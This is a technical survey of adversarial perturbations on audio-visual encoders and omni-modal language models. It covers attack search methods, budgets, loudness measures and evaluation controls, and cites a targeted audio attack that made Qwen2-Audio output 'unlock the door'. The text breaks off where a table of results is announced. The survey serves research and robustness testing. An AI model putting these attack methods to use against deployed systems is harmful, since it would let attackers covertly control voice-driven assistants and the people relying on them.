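# Adversarial attacks on one stream of audio-visual encoders and omni-modal models

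## The models, the attack and the reasons to expect robustness

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, and later work extended it to speech recognition. In a model that takes both audio and video, a single-stream perturbation alters one of the two and leaves every other input intact. This raises the question of whether the model can still answer correctly by using the unaltered stream. For example, if an attacker alters the soundtrack of a clip of a barking dog, the video still shows the dog.

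Much depends on where in the model sound and picture meet, and four families of models differ on this point.

### Where sound and picture meet

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a model of this kind in three steps. A separate encoder for each type of input turns raw sound or pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the content. A fusion function then merges the features, and an output stage turns the result into an answer. The model families differ mainly in how they merge features and in their training objectives.

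A task-specific fusion network learns a single task from labelled examples. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, built one to recognise events such as chopping wood or playing the cello. A small convolutional network processes the sound wave, and a standard ResNet-type image network processes a video frame. The two feature vectors are then joined end to end (concatenation), and one fully connected layer turns them into a probability for each event. Tian and Xu also tried adding the vectors, as well as variants in which the features of one stream rescale those of the other. Because only a single linear layer follows the concatenation, the score of every class is the sum of one term from the sound and one from the picture, as it is with addition.

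A self-supervised audio-visual encoder learns from unlabelled video before its users adapt it to a labelled task. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced AV-HuBERT, an encoder of this kind for speech. A ResNet processes images of the speaker's lips and a single linear layer processes the sound. The model joins the two sets of features at each moment and passes the resulting sequence to a transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other. During pretraining, Shi and colleagues mask stretches of each stream, and the network has to predict the cluster z_t of similar moments to which each masked moment t belongs. The loss is the sum of −log p(z_t) over the masked moments. The clusters come from simple acoustic measurements in the first round and from the network's own features in later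 ones. To mask video, they replace the original frames with a stretch from elsewhere in the same recording, so the network has to detect the substitution before it can infer what belonged there. They also occasionally drop a whole stream to keep the model from relying too much on sound.

CAV-MAE, from Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder*, deals with general events instead of speech. It treats ten seconds of sound as a spectrogram, an image of the energy at each frequency over time, and cuts it into 512 patches. A single video frame gives another 196. Gong and colleagues hide 75% of the patches in each stream, run what remains through two separate 11-layer transformers, and join the streams in one further layer. The training loss has two parts:

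L = L_r + 0.01 · L_c

The reconstruction loss L_r is the squared error in filling in the hidden patches. The contrastive loss L_c pulls together the vectors of a soundtrack and a frame from the same clip and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To compute L_c, the joint layer processes each stream separately, because otherwise each vector would already contain information from the other stream and the task would be trivial. A successor, *CAV-MAE Sync* (2025), replaces the single vector for the whole soundtrack with a series of vectors aligned in time with the frames.

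Georgescu, Fonseca and colleagues (2022), in *Audiovisual Masked Autoencoders*, compared several points at which a model can combine the audio and visual streams. In early fusion, one transformer processes both streams from the start. In mid-fusion, the first layers are separate and only the last few are shared. AV-HuBERT is close to the early design, while CAV-MAE is a mid-fusion model with just one shared layer. An attacker who alters the sound therefore disturbs nearly all of AV-HuBERT's transformer, but leaves CAV-MAE's visual features unchanged until the last layer.

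In a shared-embedding encoder the streams need not meet at all. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, trained separate encoders for six kinds of input, sound, images and text among them, to place matching items close together in one vector space. For the vector q_i of an image and the vector k_i of the sound that came with it, the loss is

−log [ exp(q_i · k_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / τ) ]

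where j runs over all the sounds in the training batch and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from true matches. Text has vectors in the same space, so ImageBind can classify a sound without further training: it compares the sound's vector with the vectors of phrases that describe the candidate classes and takes the closest. There is no fusion layer. Girdhar and colleagues combine streams by adding vectors, and a picture of fruit plus the sound of birds then retrieves pictures of birds among fruit. An application that uses the sound vector alone has no clean stream to fall back on, whatever the camera recorded.

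An omni-modal model is a language model that takes audio, video and text together. Its encoders turn sound and frames into sequences of vectors, and small networks, usually called projectors, convert these into the format the language model uses for words. In MiniMind-O, a small open model, the projected vectors of an image replace a run of placeholder positions in the input text (*MiniMind-O Technical Report*, 2026). VideoLLaMA 2 uses the same design with two branches, which work independently, and sound and picture interact only inside the language model (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, *VideoLLaMA 2*, 2024).

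Developers of newer models have put more work into timing. In Qwen3-Omni, from Alibaba's Qwen team, every 80 milliseconds of sound gets a time index, and the video frames get indices on the same clock (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025)). Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni, had cut both streams into two-second chunks (*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025)). For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team switched to interleaving the two streams and inserting the time in seconds as ordinary text because, according to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the earlier indices became too sparse in long videos.

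The families overlap. The first Video-LLaMA, for instance, connected ImageBind's audio encoder to a language model (*Video-LLaMA*, 2023).

### The attack as a search

Write a for the audio, v for the video, y for the correct answer and F for the model. The loss L is the number that training pushes down; it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. An attack on the audio alone looks for the change δ that solves

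maximise L(F(a + δ, v), y) over δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every audio sample i.

The cap ε is the perturbation budget. Sound samples and pixels have different units, so each stream needs its own budget. Tian and Xu state the problem with both budgets and get the single-stream attack by setting one of them to zero. The clean video v stays in the formula, so the attacker must find a sound that works alongside that video. This is harder than fooling an audio-only model, but the search takes the video into account from the beginning.

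This version is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attacker instead picks a particular wrong answer and minimises the loss for it. With an omni-modal model the answer is text, and the loss is the sum of the losses on its words or word fragments.

The simplest way to search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The gradient of the loss with respect to the audio gives, for each sample, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM computes it once and moves every sample by the full budget in that direction:

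δ = ε · sign(∇_a L)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success with a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker changes each sample by ε = 0.001, on a scale where full volume is 1. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the changes push the total in the same direction, and it rises by 0.001 × 0.1 × 16,000 = 1.6. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the total by about 0.013, because most of its changes cancel out.

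Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far this explanation applies. The measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) indicate that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the linearity assumption behind the explanation. FGSM still works, and the arithmetic about random noise still illustrates why random and adversarial disturbances differ.

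Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Each time, it computes the gradient at the current point, moves each sample by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any sample that has gone beyond ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard test because of this conjecture. PGD can show that a model isn't robust, but it can't prove that a model is, because it may miss a harmful perturbation.

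Both methods use the gradient, which is computed using the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and must either estimate useful directions from many queries or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Which setting applies depends on how the developer releases the model. The Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3-Omni, so anyone with the hardware can run PGD on it. The team instead offers Qwen3.5-Omni to the public through an online interface.

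The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. If a model classifies 160 of 200 clips correctly before the attack, and only 40 of those 160 after it, the attack success rate is 120/160, or 75%. The rate excludes the 40 clips that the model misclassified before the attack, because the attack did not cause those errors.

Published figures do not all follow this definition. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that divides the number of outputs matching the attacker's chosen target by the total number of test samples. If the attacker in the example wanted one particular wrong answer and got it on 90 of the 200 clips, this formula gives 45% for the same attack. Speech transcripts can be partly right, so they need another measure, usually the word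 error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

### Reasons to expect robustness

A model under attack can use the clean stream to answer correctly only if that stream contains the answer and the model relies on it. Pretraining might also make the attacked stream harder to disturb, which would help even if the clean stream were useless.

Whether the clean stream contains the answer depends on the task and on which stream is clean. In speech recognition, AV-HuBERT at its best gets 26.9% of words wrong from the lips alone, compared with error rates below 2% from clean sound. Part of this gap cannot be closed, because "p" and "b" look the same on the lips, as do "f" and "v", and only context can separate them. An attack on the sound therefore removes most of what the model relies on, while an attack on the video leaves nearly all of it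 intact. For general events, the overlap between the streams varies from clip to clip. A cello can be both seen and heard, but Tian and Xu note that sound and picture are sometimes not fully related in one of their two datasets, a collection of YouTube clips. With an omni-modal model, the user's question may also concern only one stream. For example, the picture does not help answer a question about what an off-screen voice said.

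To rely on the clean stream, a model must detect, for each input, that the other stream is corrupted. A plain concatenation network has little means of doing this, because its final weights are the same for every clip. A transformer can in principle shift its attention from one stream to the other. There is also evidence that models learn to do something like this for ordinary noise. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) found that adding video cut the word error rate of a pretrained AV-HuBERT in noise from 29.1% to 6.9%. However, they had trained it on noisy sound, and they warn that a recogniser trained in clean conditions may rely too much on audio. An adversarial perturbation may also be harder to detect than ordinary noise. A good one might make the audio encoder produce features that resemble a clear recording of something else, and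 nothing in those features would show that the audio was the corrupted stream. People do not simply choose the reliable sense either. In the McGurk effect, which Tian and Xu took as their starting point, a listener who hears one syllable and sees the lips form another perceives a third.

The argument from pretraining is that a network trained to fill in missing patches or frames cannot depend on a few fragile details, so its features should change less when someone alters the input. Results in ordinary noise fit this argument. In the same study, pretraining on clean video cut the error rate in noise from 14.8% to 6.9%. But masking removes parts of the input at random, whereas an attacker chooses changes deliberately. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that pretraining did not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. This is weak evidence about today's models, which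 are far larger and trained on far more data, but it shows that pretraining does not automatically make a model robust to attack.

### Reasons to doubt it

Any model that uses sound lets an attacker influence its output through the sound. If a legitimate change in the sound can change the answer, the loss has a gradient with respect to the sound, which FGSM and PGD can use. A model is completely protected only if it ignores the sound, and then it gains nothing from having it. Tian and Xu attribute the weakness of their networks to the attempt to make full use of both streams.

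The linear example above shows how a model can answer wrongly even when one stream is clean and favours the correct class. Suppose the sound favours the correct class by 0.8 and the picture favours it by 0.6, for a total margin of 1.4. An attack that lowers the audio term by 1.6 brings the total to −0.2, and the model answers wrongly. A model that had only the picture would have had a margin of 0.6 and answered correctly. In a design that adds up the evidence, a clean stream increases the shift an attack needs by a fixed amount, and an attacker who can produce that larger shift still succeeds. This calculation would not apply to a model that caps the influence of each stream or discounts a stream that disagrees with everything else. Whether large transformers have learned to do either is an empirical question.

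The other doubt concerns what training asks for. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples in the data. Mądry and colleagues contrast this with a different objective, which minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximum is the attack itself, and ordinary training leaves it out. So do the pretraining losses described above. Predicting masked clusters, filling in patches and matching sounds to images all reward good average performance on natural or randomly masked video. Adding random noise to the training data does not make up for the omission, because noise almost never produces the harmful combination of signs, as the 0.013 and the 1.6 illustrate. Large models may also inherit weaknesses from their parts. Jain and colleagues point out that encoders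 pretrained on a single kind of input bring their vulnerabilities with them, and many systems use such encoders unchanged. ImageBind, for example, uses the image encoder from OpenCLIP, a public model, which Girdhar and colleagues kept frozen while they trained the encoders for sound and the other new inputs.

None of this establishes how large the effect is. A gradient can be too weak to change an answer within a small perturbation budget, and a network can become robust by training on large and varied data even if its loss has no term for robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to do well on clean images. Large pretrained models have that capacity, but the networks in which Mądry and colleagues saw it help had been trained on adversarial examples.

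## Choosing the attacked stream and the size of the perturbation

How robust a model appears depends heavily on which stream the tester attacks and how large a perturbation the tester allows. Published tests differ in both of these and in several other ways, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

### The attacker's options

To test whether sound and picture can substitute for each other, a tester needs to attack each in turn. A speech recogniser that stays accurate under an attack on the video may not be using the lip movements at all. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attack only the sound input of omni-modal models. They argue that this is the more realistic threat, because an attacker can compromise a microphone or play sound near it without altering the video.

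The search described above finds a new perturbation for each clip. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every clip, so the search maximises the average loss over many clips instead of the loss on one. The perturbation that Hussain and colleagues use lasts ten seconds (160,000 samples) and repeats if the clip is longer. An attacker can prepare it in advance without knowing what the microphone will pick up. But one δ has to work against many different soundtracks and videos, which can make it much weaker. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of perturbation on models that remove background noise from speech. Inaudible perturbations computed for a single utterance turned the output into gibberish, while inaudible universal ones degraded it only slightly. A model that withstands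 a universal perturbation may therefore still fail against one computed for a specific clip.

The attacker's goal affects how often an attack succeeds by chance. Loud noise makes a model answer some questions wrongly, and all of those errors count as successes for an untargeted attack. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) made Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound but no video, output phrases such as "unlock the door", which noise would hardly ever produce. A targeted success is therefore stronger evidence that the attacker controls the model, but a targeted failure is weak evidence of robustness because the model may have given some other wrong answer.

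Most tests are digital, meaning that the tester adds δ to the file. If the attacker plays the perturbation through a loudspeaker instead, the room alters it on the way to the microphone. Schwarzer and colleagues simulate this by passing speech, background noise and perturbation through a room impulse response, which describes how a room echoes a click. Three of their four models remained highly vulnerable, but the attack needed a limit 6 dB looser, and a slight crackling became audible. Real rooms do not necessarily stop such attacks either. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a speech recogniser still had a word error rate of 78.23% on attacked speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a smartphone's microphone. Hussain and colleagues tested only digitally, so it is unknown whether their perturbations would survive a room. A digital test is a harder test of whether a clean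 stream helps the model, because the attacker's sound arrives exactly as computed.

### Waveforms, spectrograms and pixels

Most audio encoders process features computed from the waveform rather than the waveform itself. The pipeline that Hussain and colleagues use for VideoLLaMA 2 cuts the sound into 25-millisecond slices, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as people hear pitch. The result is a mel spectrogram, usually on a logarithmic scale. Every step is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss can pass back through the spectrogram to the individual audio samples.

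A tester can also skip the waveform and alter the spectrogram as if it were a picture. This is simpler, but there may be no sound that produces the altered spectrogram. Neighbouring slices share 15 milliseconds of sound, so changing the sound can't alter one column of the spectrogram without altering its neighbours. The spectrogram also omits the phase (the position of each wave in its cycle), and the mel bands merge separate frequencies. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this loss of information as a defence, converting incoming sound to a mel spectrogram and back to disrupt any perturbation.

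Researchers disagree about how much the problem matters. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) notes that a white-box attacker can feed in a spectrogram directly while a black-box attacker has to submit a waveform, and treats the conversion as posing no technical difficulty. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) had more mixed results in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked spectrograms of music, turned them back into sound and fed the result to a second network that takes waveforms. When they used ordinary spectrograms and reconstructed the sound with the original phase, the second network's accuracy fell from 77.99% to 27.91%. They did not try this with mel spectrograms, because even untouched clips came back with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8.71 dB, which means the noise had about 13% of the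 music's energy.

An attack on the spectrogram therefore measures the encoder's sensitivity, but may overstate what an attacker could do with a sound that a loudspeaker can play. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* produces playable audio by perturbing acoustic features and then using a vocoder, a network that converts such features into speech.

Perturbing pixels causes fewer problems, because a video file can store almost any picture. But sixteen colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 2.4 million values, far more than the 160,000 samples in ten seconds of sound. In the linear example above, the damage grows with the number of values the attacker can change, so using the same ε for both streams would not make the attacks equally strong.

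### Why the caps do not compare

Three recent studies show how far apart the budgets are.

| Study | Attack | Values under the cap | Cap ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | per-input | the encoder's input | 2/255 to 8/255 |
| Ziv and colleagues | universal, targeted | waveform samples | 0.02 |
| Hussain and colleagues | universal, untargeted | waveform samples, before rescaling | 0.3 to 1.0 |

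The first row is from *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested ImageBind and two similar models using the same caps for images, video and sound. In an image, a pixel has 256 brightness levels, and a cap of 2/255 lets it shift by up to two of them. ImageBind's audio encoder takes a spectrogram, so for sound the cap most naturally applies to the spectrogram's normalised values. If one unit on that scale stands for 20 dB, a cap of 2/255 lets the energy in each cell of the spectrogram change by up to 0.16 dB, or about 4%.

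This limit is relative, so a loud cell can change a lot in absolute terms and a silent one hardly at all. A cap on the waveform is absolute and allows the same change during a pause as during a shout. So although the 0.02 that Ziv and colleagues used is two and a half times 2/255 (about 0.008), the perturbation they allowed was not necessarily two and a half times as large.

The other two rows share a unit, in which full volume is 1. A cap of 0.3 is 15 times as high as 0.02 and allows 225 times the energy, while a cap of 1.0 allows 2,500 times the energy that 0.02 does. At 1.0, the perturbation can be as loud as the file format permits, so the cap hardly constrains it. Hussain and colleagues also divide the sum of clip and perturbation by its peak to bring it back into range. If the sum peaks at 1.25, this reduces the original sound's amplitude by 20%, a further change that ε does not measure.

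Even within one study that uses a single cap, the size of the perturbation relative to the sound varies from clip to clip. A perturbation that sits at ±0.02 throughout is 14 dB weaker than a clip with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.1, but 6 dB stronger than a quiet clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.01.

### Measuring loudness with SI-SNR

A measure that compares the perturbation with the clip avoids some of these problems. The usual one is the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR), also called SI-SDR. Let x be the clean sound and x̂ the attacked one, both shifted to have an average of zero. The calculation first finds the part of x̂ that is a louder or quieter copy of x, and counts everything else as noise:

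s = (⟨x̂, x⟩ / ‖x‖²) · x

e = x̂ − s

SI-SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖s‖² / ‖e‖²)

Here ⟨x̂, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching samples, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares, which is the energy. To convert a value back into an energy ratio, reverse the logarithm:

noise energy / signal energy = 10^(−SI-SNR/10)

For −1.77 dB, this is 10^0.177, or about 1.5. If the perturbation is unrelated to the clip, as is roughly true of a universal perturbation, s is close to x and the noise is the perturbation. The perturbation then has about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound.

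Hussain and colleagues optimised their perturbations for several different aims, with attack success rates of up to 96%. Three of them compare as follows, with the energy ratios worked out from the formula:

| What the perturbation was optimised to disrupt | SI-SNR | Perturbation energy relative to the original | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder's features | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times | 0.08 |
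| All targets combined | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times | 0.14 |
| Probability of the correct answer | −11.48 dB | 14 times | 0.22 |

These perturbations are loud. Koerich and colleagues cite earlier work that put the threshold for imperceptible noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, where the noise has 1% of the signal's energy. That threshold may be too low, since their perturbations averaged 14.6 or 20.2 dB, depending on the attack, and their listeners noticed a difference in every pair of clips. There were only four listeners, and most described the difference as a small background noise that did not affect which genre they heard.

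SI-SNR also has limitations. It ignores changes in volume, as *SDR* (2018) points out. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) adds that one short burst can skew the value for a whole clip, and that the measure penalises noise that does not reduce intelligibility. It also ignores masking, which occurs when a louder sound of similar pitch makes a faint one inaudible.

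Schwarzer and colleagues build masking into the attack. They compute a separate limit for each moment and frequency band from the sound already there, and keep the perturbation at least 12 dB below it. In their comparison, perturbations under simple norm caps had to be more audible to do the same damage. They then tightened the limit to 16 dB and ran an ABX test, in which a listener says which of two versions a third one matches. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. A listening test is much better evidence that a perturbation is hidden than any cap or ratio.

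### LPIPS on spectrograms

The last column of the table gives a different measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which comes from research on pictures. Hussain and colleagues turn the clean and the attacked sound into log-mel spectrograms, S and S̃, and feed both as images to a network such as AlexNet or VGG. LPIPS is the weighted squared difference between the network's internal features φ, averaged over the positions in each layer l and summed over layers:

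LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(S)_{hw} − φ_l(S̃)_{hw})‖²

H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's feature map, and w_l holds weights learned in advance. Identical spectrograms score 0. Hussain and colleagues describe 0.08 as low perceptual distortion, although the perturbation has more energy than the sound it is added to.

Both numbers can be right, because the logarithmic scale compresses large differences. Suppose the perturbation spreads its energy over time and frequency just as the clip does. Adding 1.5 times the original energy to a cell of the spectrogram raises it by 10 · log₁₀(2.5), or 4 dB. If the image covers a range of 80 dB from black to white, the cell brightens by 5% of that range. A steady noise therefore looks like a faint haze over a picture with its outlines intact. The feature networks learned from photographs which differences between pictures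 matter, so comparing their features doesn't measure what a listener would hear. Koerich and colleagues had found the same mismatch in 2019, when perturbations that they could not see in the spectrogram were audible in the sound.

### Three controls

An attack is harder to notice if people can't hear the perturbation. Separately, to judge whether the clean stream helps, a tester needs to know how the same model behaves when the sound is merely noisy, absent or wrong.

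The noise control replaces the perturbation with random noise of equal loudness. Ziv and colleagues ran a version of this control with five random perturbations under the same cap of 0.02, and none triggered the target phrase. This rules out accidental success, but a result near zero was expected anyway for a targeted attack. The same cap does not guarantee the same loudness. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a third of the energy of a perturbation that sits at ±ε throughout, which makes it 4.8 dB quieter. A fairer control scales the noise until its SI-SNR matches that of the attack on each clip. Playing the optimised perturbation backwards would be stricter, since it keeps the same energy and overall mix of frequencies. Hussain and colleagues started their search from a recording of ringing bells, so the unoptimised bells at matched loudness would be an obvious comparison for their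 attack.

In the second control, the tester removes the attacked stream and measures the model's accuracy without it, called the remaining-stream accuracy. How the tester removes the stream can affect the result. Many omni-modal models accept a video with no soundtrack, but a network always trained on both streams may process silence as an unusual sound and do worse than the picture alone would allow. Training a separate model on the picture alone shows how much information the picture contains, but the model under test may extract less.

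In the third control, the tester replaces the attacked stream with a natural recording that the attacker did not optimise, taken from another clip with a different correct answer. This comparison is especially relevant to loud perturbations. At −11.48 dB, about 93% of the energy in the attacked soundtrack comes from the perturbation, so the attack is already close to a swap. Hussain and colleagues report none of the three controls.

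An invented example shows how much depends on them. A model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with clean sound and picture, and 600 after an attack on the sound, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The loss of 30 points has two parts:

clean − attacked = (clean − remaining-stream) + (remaining-stream − attacked)

If the remaining-stream accuracy is 60%, the parts are 30 and 0. The attack did no more damage than removing the sound would have, and the model was still as accurate as it is with the picture alone. If the remaining-stream accuracy is 85%, the parts are 5 and 25. Removing the sound would have lowered accuracy by only 5 points, but the altered sound led the model to wrong answers on at least 250 questions that it could answer from the picture. Only in this second case did the clean stream fail to protect a model that could have used it. The attack success rate is the same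 in both cases, at 33% if the attack corrected none of the original errors.

An attack on the sound can mislead the model on some questions even when accuracy under attack equals the remaining-stream accuracy. Suppose both are 60% on a set of 1,000 questions, so the model answers 600 correctly in each condition. If it answers only 500 questions correctly in both conditions, the attack misled it on 100 questions, and the sound still helped it on 100 others. It is therefore better to count the questions that the model answers correctly with the sound removed but incorrectly with the sound attacked.

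The other controls help explain the 25 points in the second case. If random noise of equal loudness leaves accuracy at 84%, loudness alone is not the cause. If soundtracks from other clips also lower accuracy to 60%, the model tends to follow the audio even when it contradicts the picture, and an attacker could exploit that without gradients. If accuracy stays at 83% with those soundtracks, the model handles ordinary contradictions between sound and picture, and the drop comes from the optimised perturbation.

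## Testing self-supervised encoders

Researchers have tested AV-HuBERT thoroughly in ordinary noise, but apparently nobody has published an adversarial attack on it. Researchers have attacked audio-only speech encoders and shared-embedding encoders, but always with a single input. These results show how easily an attacker can disturb pretrained features, but they give only indirect evidence on whether a clean second stream would help.

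### AV-HuBERT in ordinary noise

During pretraining, AV-HuBERT often has little more than one stream to work from. In the last of five rounds, Shi and colleagues mask 80% of the audio frames but only 30% of the video frames, and place the two sets of masks independently. In a clip with both streams, the sound is therefore masked while the lips are visible about 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The network must then predict the cluster from the lips and any sound that remains nearby. The predictions also become finer as the number of clusters grows from 100 in the first round to 2,000 in the last.

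The occasional removal of a stream, called modality dropout, lasts for an entire clip. If f_a and f_v are the audio and video features, the transformer receives

- (f_a, f_v) with probability 0.5,
- (f_a, 0) with probability 0.25,
- (0, f_v) with probability 0.25.

In lip reading, a smaller version of the model got 55.3% of words wrong with the dropout and 57.0% without it. On the clips used for tuning, the error rates were 46.8% with it and 55.2% without it. The test used no sound, so it shows that dropout improves lip reading, but not that it helps the model ignore bad sound.

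Shi and colleagues later trained the model on noisy speech. They mixed noise into a quarter of the training clips at 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the speech. The noise was music, natural sounds, babble (many voices at once) or one other speaker. During pretraining they computed the target clusters from the clean recording, so the network learned to give the same answer with and without noise. They then fine-tuned it on 433 hours of transcribed video, without masking or modality dropout. The table gives the resulting word error rates at two noise levels. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the energy of the speech.

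| Noise | −10 dB, sound only | −10 dB, sound and lips | 0 dB, sound only | 0 dB, sound and lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | 97.5% | 34.9% | 15.7% | 5.8% |
| One other speaker | 81.7% | 11.4% | 37.3% | 2.9% |
| Music and natural sounds | 38.7% | 9.7% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

On clean speech, adding lip video barely changed the word error rate, lowering it from 1.6% to 1.4%. In noise, it cut the average error rate from 25.8% to 5.8% across all the noise types and five levels from −10 to 10 dB.

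A version of AV-HuBERT of the same size, fine-tuned on the same 433 hours but without any sound, got 28.6% of words wrong. At −10 dB, the combined model does far better than this lip-reading model when the noise is a second speaker. The soundtrack is nearly useless by itself, but the lips show which voice to follow. When the noise is babble, the combined model does worse than the lip-reading model. The two models were trained separately, so the lip-reading score is not exactly the combined model's remaining-stream accuracy, but the comparison suggests that even random noise can pull the model away from answers that the clean video supports.

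Much of this tolerance comes from hearing noise in training. Shi and colleagues also compared smaller models fine-tuned on 30 hours of video:

| Where training included noise | Word error rate in noise, sound and lips |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 13.1% |
| Pretraining only | 12.5% |
| Both | 10.3% |

Noisy pretraining also helped most, compared with training from scratch, at around 0 dB, the level used in training. So the model seems to have learned to handle a particular kind of disturbance, and neither stage of training included adversarial perturbations.

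### Why tolerance of noise is not enough

In the earlier linear example, the attack shifted the model's total about 126 times as far as random noise of the same size. Random noise would need 126 times the amplitude (42 dB more) to do the same damage. If such a model can only just cope with random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, it would fail under an adversarial perturbation at 42 dB, which has about 1/16,000 of the energy of the speech. Real networks aren't linear, so the gap will differ, but a model that scores well in babble at −10 dB may still fail under a perturbation that nobody can hear.

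Training with a missing stream has a similar limitation. Modality dropout replaces the audio features with zeros, which are the same every time and favour no particular word, whereas an attacked soundtrack can produce features that favour the wrong words. Training covers F(0, v) and F(a, v), but never F(a + δ, v) with a δ chosen to do harm. AV-HuBERT's pretraining comes closest when it substitutes video frames from elsewhere in the recording, which forces the network to detect misleading input. But those frames are natural and picked at random, and they alter the video, while an attacker would probably target the sound.

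Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, shows that a large speech model can cope well with random noise and unfamiliar recordings yet still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The white-box attacks in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) fooled Whisper models of every size on a large majority of inputs, and under untargeted attacks Whisper was no more robust than the recognisers tested before it. Whisper has no video input and learned from transcribed speech, so these results provide little evidence about lip-reading or self-supervised encoders.

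### The missing test of AV-HuBERT

No published study appears to have attacked AV-HuBERT or the audio-visual speech encoders that followed it. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (Kim et al., 2025) tested a successor called CAV2vec, but with natural noise and covered or blurred mouths. The gap matters because developers still build on AV-HuBERT. *M2S-AVSR* (2026), a speech recogniser, starts its visual branch from AV-HuBERT's weights. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) uses AV-HuBERT's features in a detector that people who make fake videos have an obvious reason to attack.

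The test would not require new methods. *Push-Pull* (2022) describes audio-only, visual-only and joint attacks on a related task, deciding whether a visible person is speaking. For AV-HuBERT, the lip-reading result can serve as a benchmark, because a model that completely ignored the attacked audio would get roughly 29% of words wrong. A much higher error rate under attack would mean the audio was misleading the model on words it could have read from the lips.

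*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) attacked recognisers by altering both streams at once. The goal was to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, at least roughly. Every attack succeeded when changes were capped at about 3% of full volume for the audio and 8 brightness levels out of 255 for the video. Cutting the audio cap to a quarter of that reduced the success rate to 67%, while halving the video cap reduced it only to 99%. The attack may have depended mostly on the audio, but the two caps were cut by different proportions and the results are averages over just ten utterances. The recognisers also predate AV-HuBERT and its kind of pretraining.

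### Attacks on audio-only speech encoders

The closest evidence on the pretraining itself comes from *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which tests attacks on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. HuBERT is the audio-only model from which AV-HuBERT takes its training method. Wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking the true content of a masked moment out of a set of distractors. Both encoders stay frozen while small networks on top of them learn nine tasks, including speech recognition, recognising the intent of a command and identifying the speaker.

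Wu and colleagues considered two attackers. One has the encoder's weights but doesn't know which task will use its features. The other lacks even those weights and computes the perturbation on a different encoder. Neither can maximise the errors on a task directly, so both push the features as far as possible from their clean values:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ over δ, with |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where z(x) averages the features from all the encoder's layers. The search is the same repeated gradient step as in PGD. As a control, they added random (Gaussian) noise at a matched noise-to-signal ratio.

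The tests used three random sets of 100 clips that the models handled perfectly or almost perfectly before the attack. The table shows four of the eighteen combinations of task and encoder.

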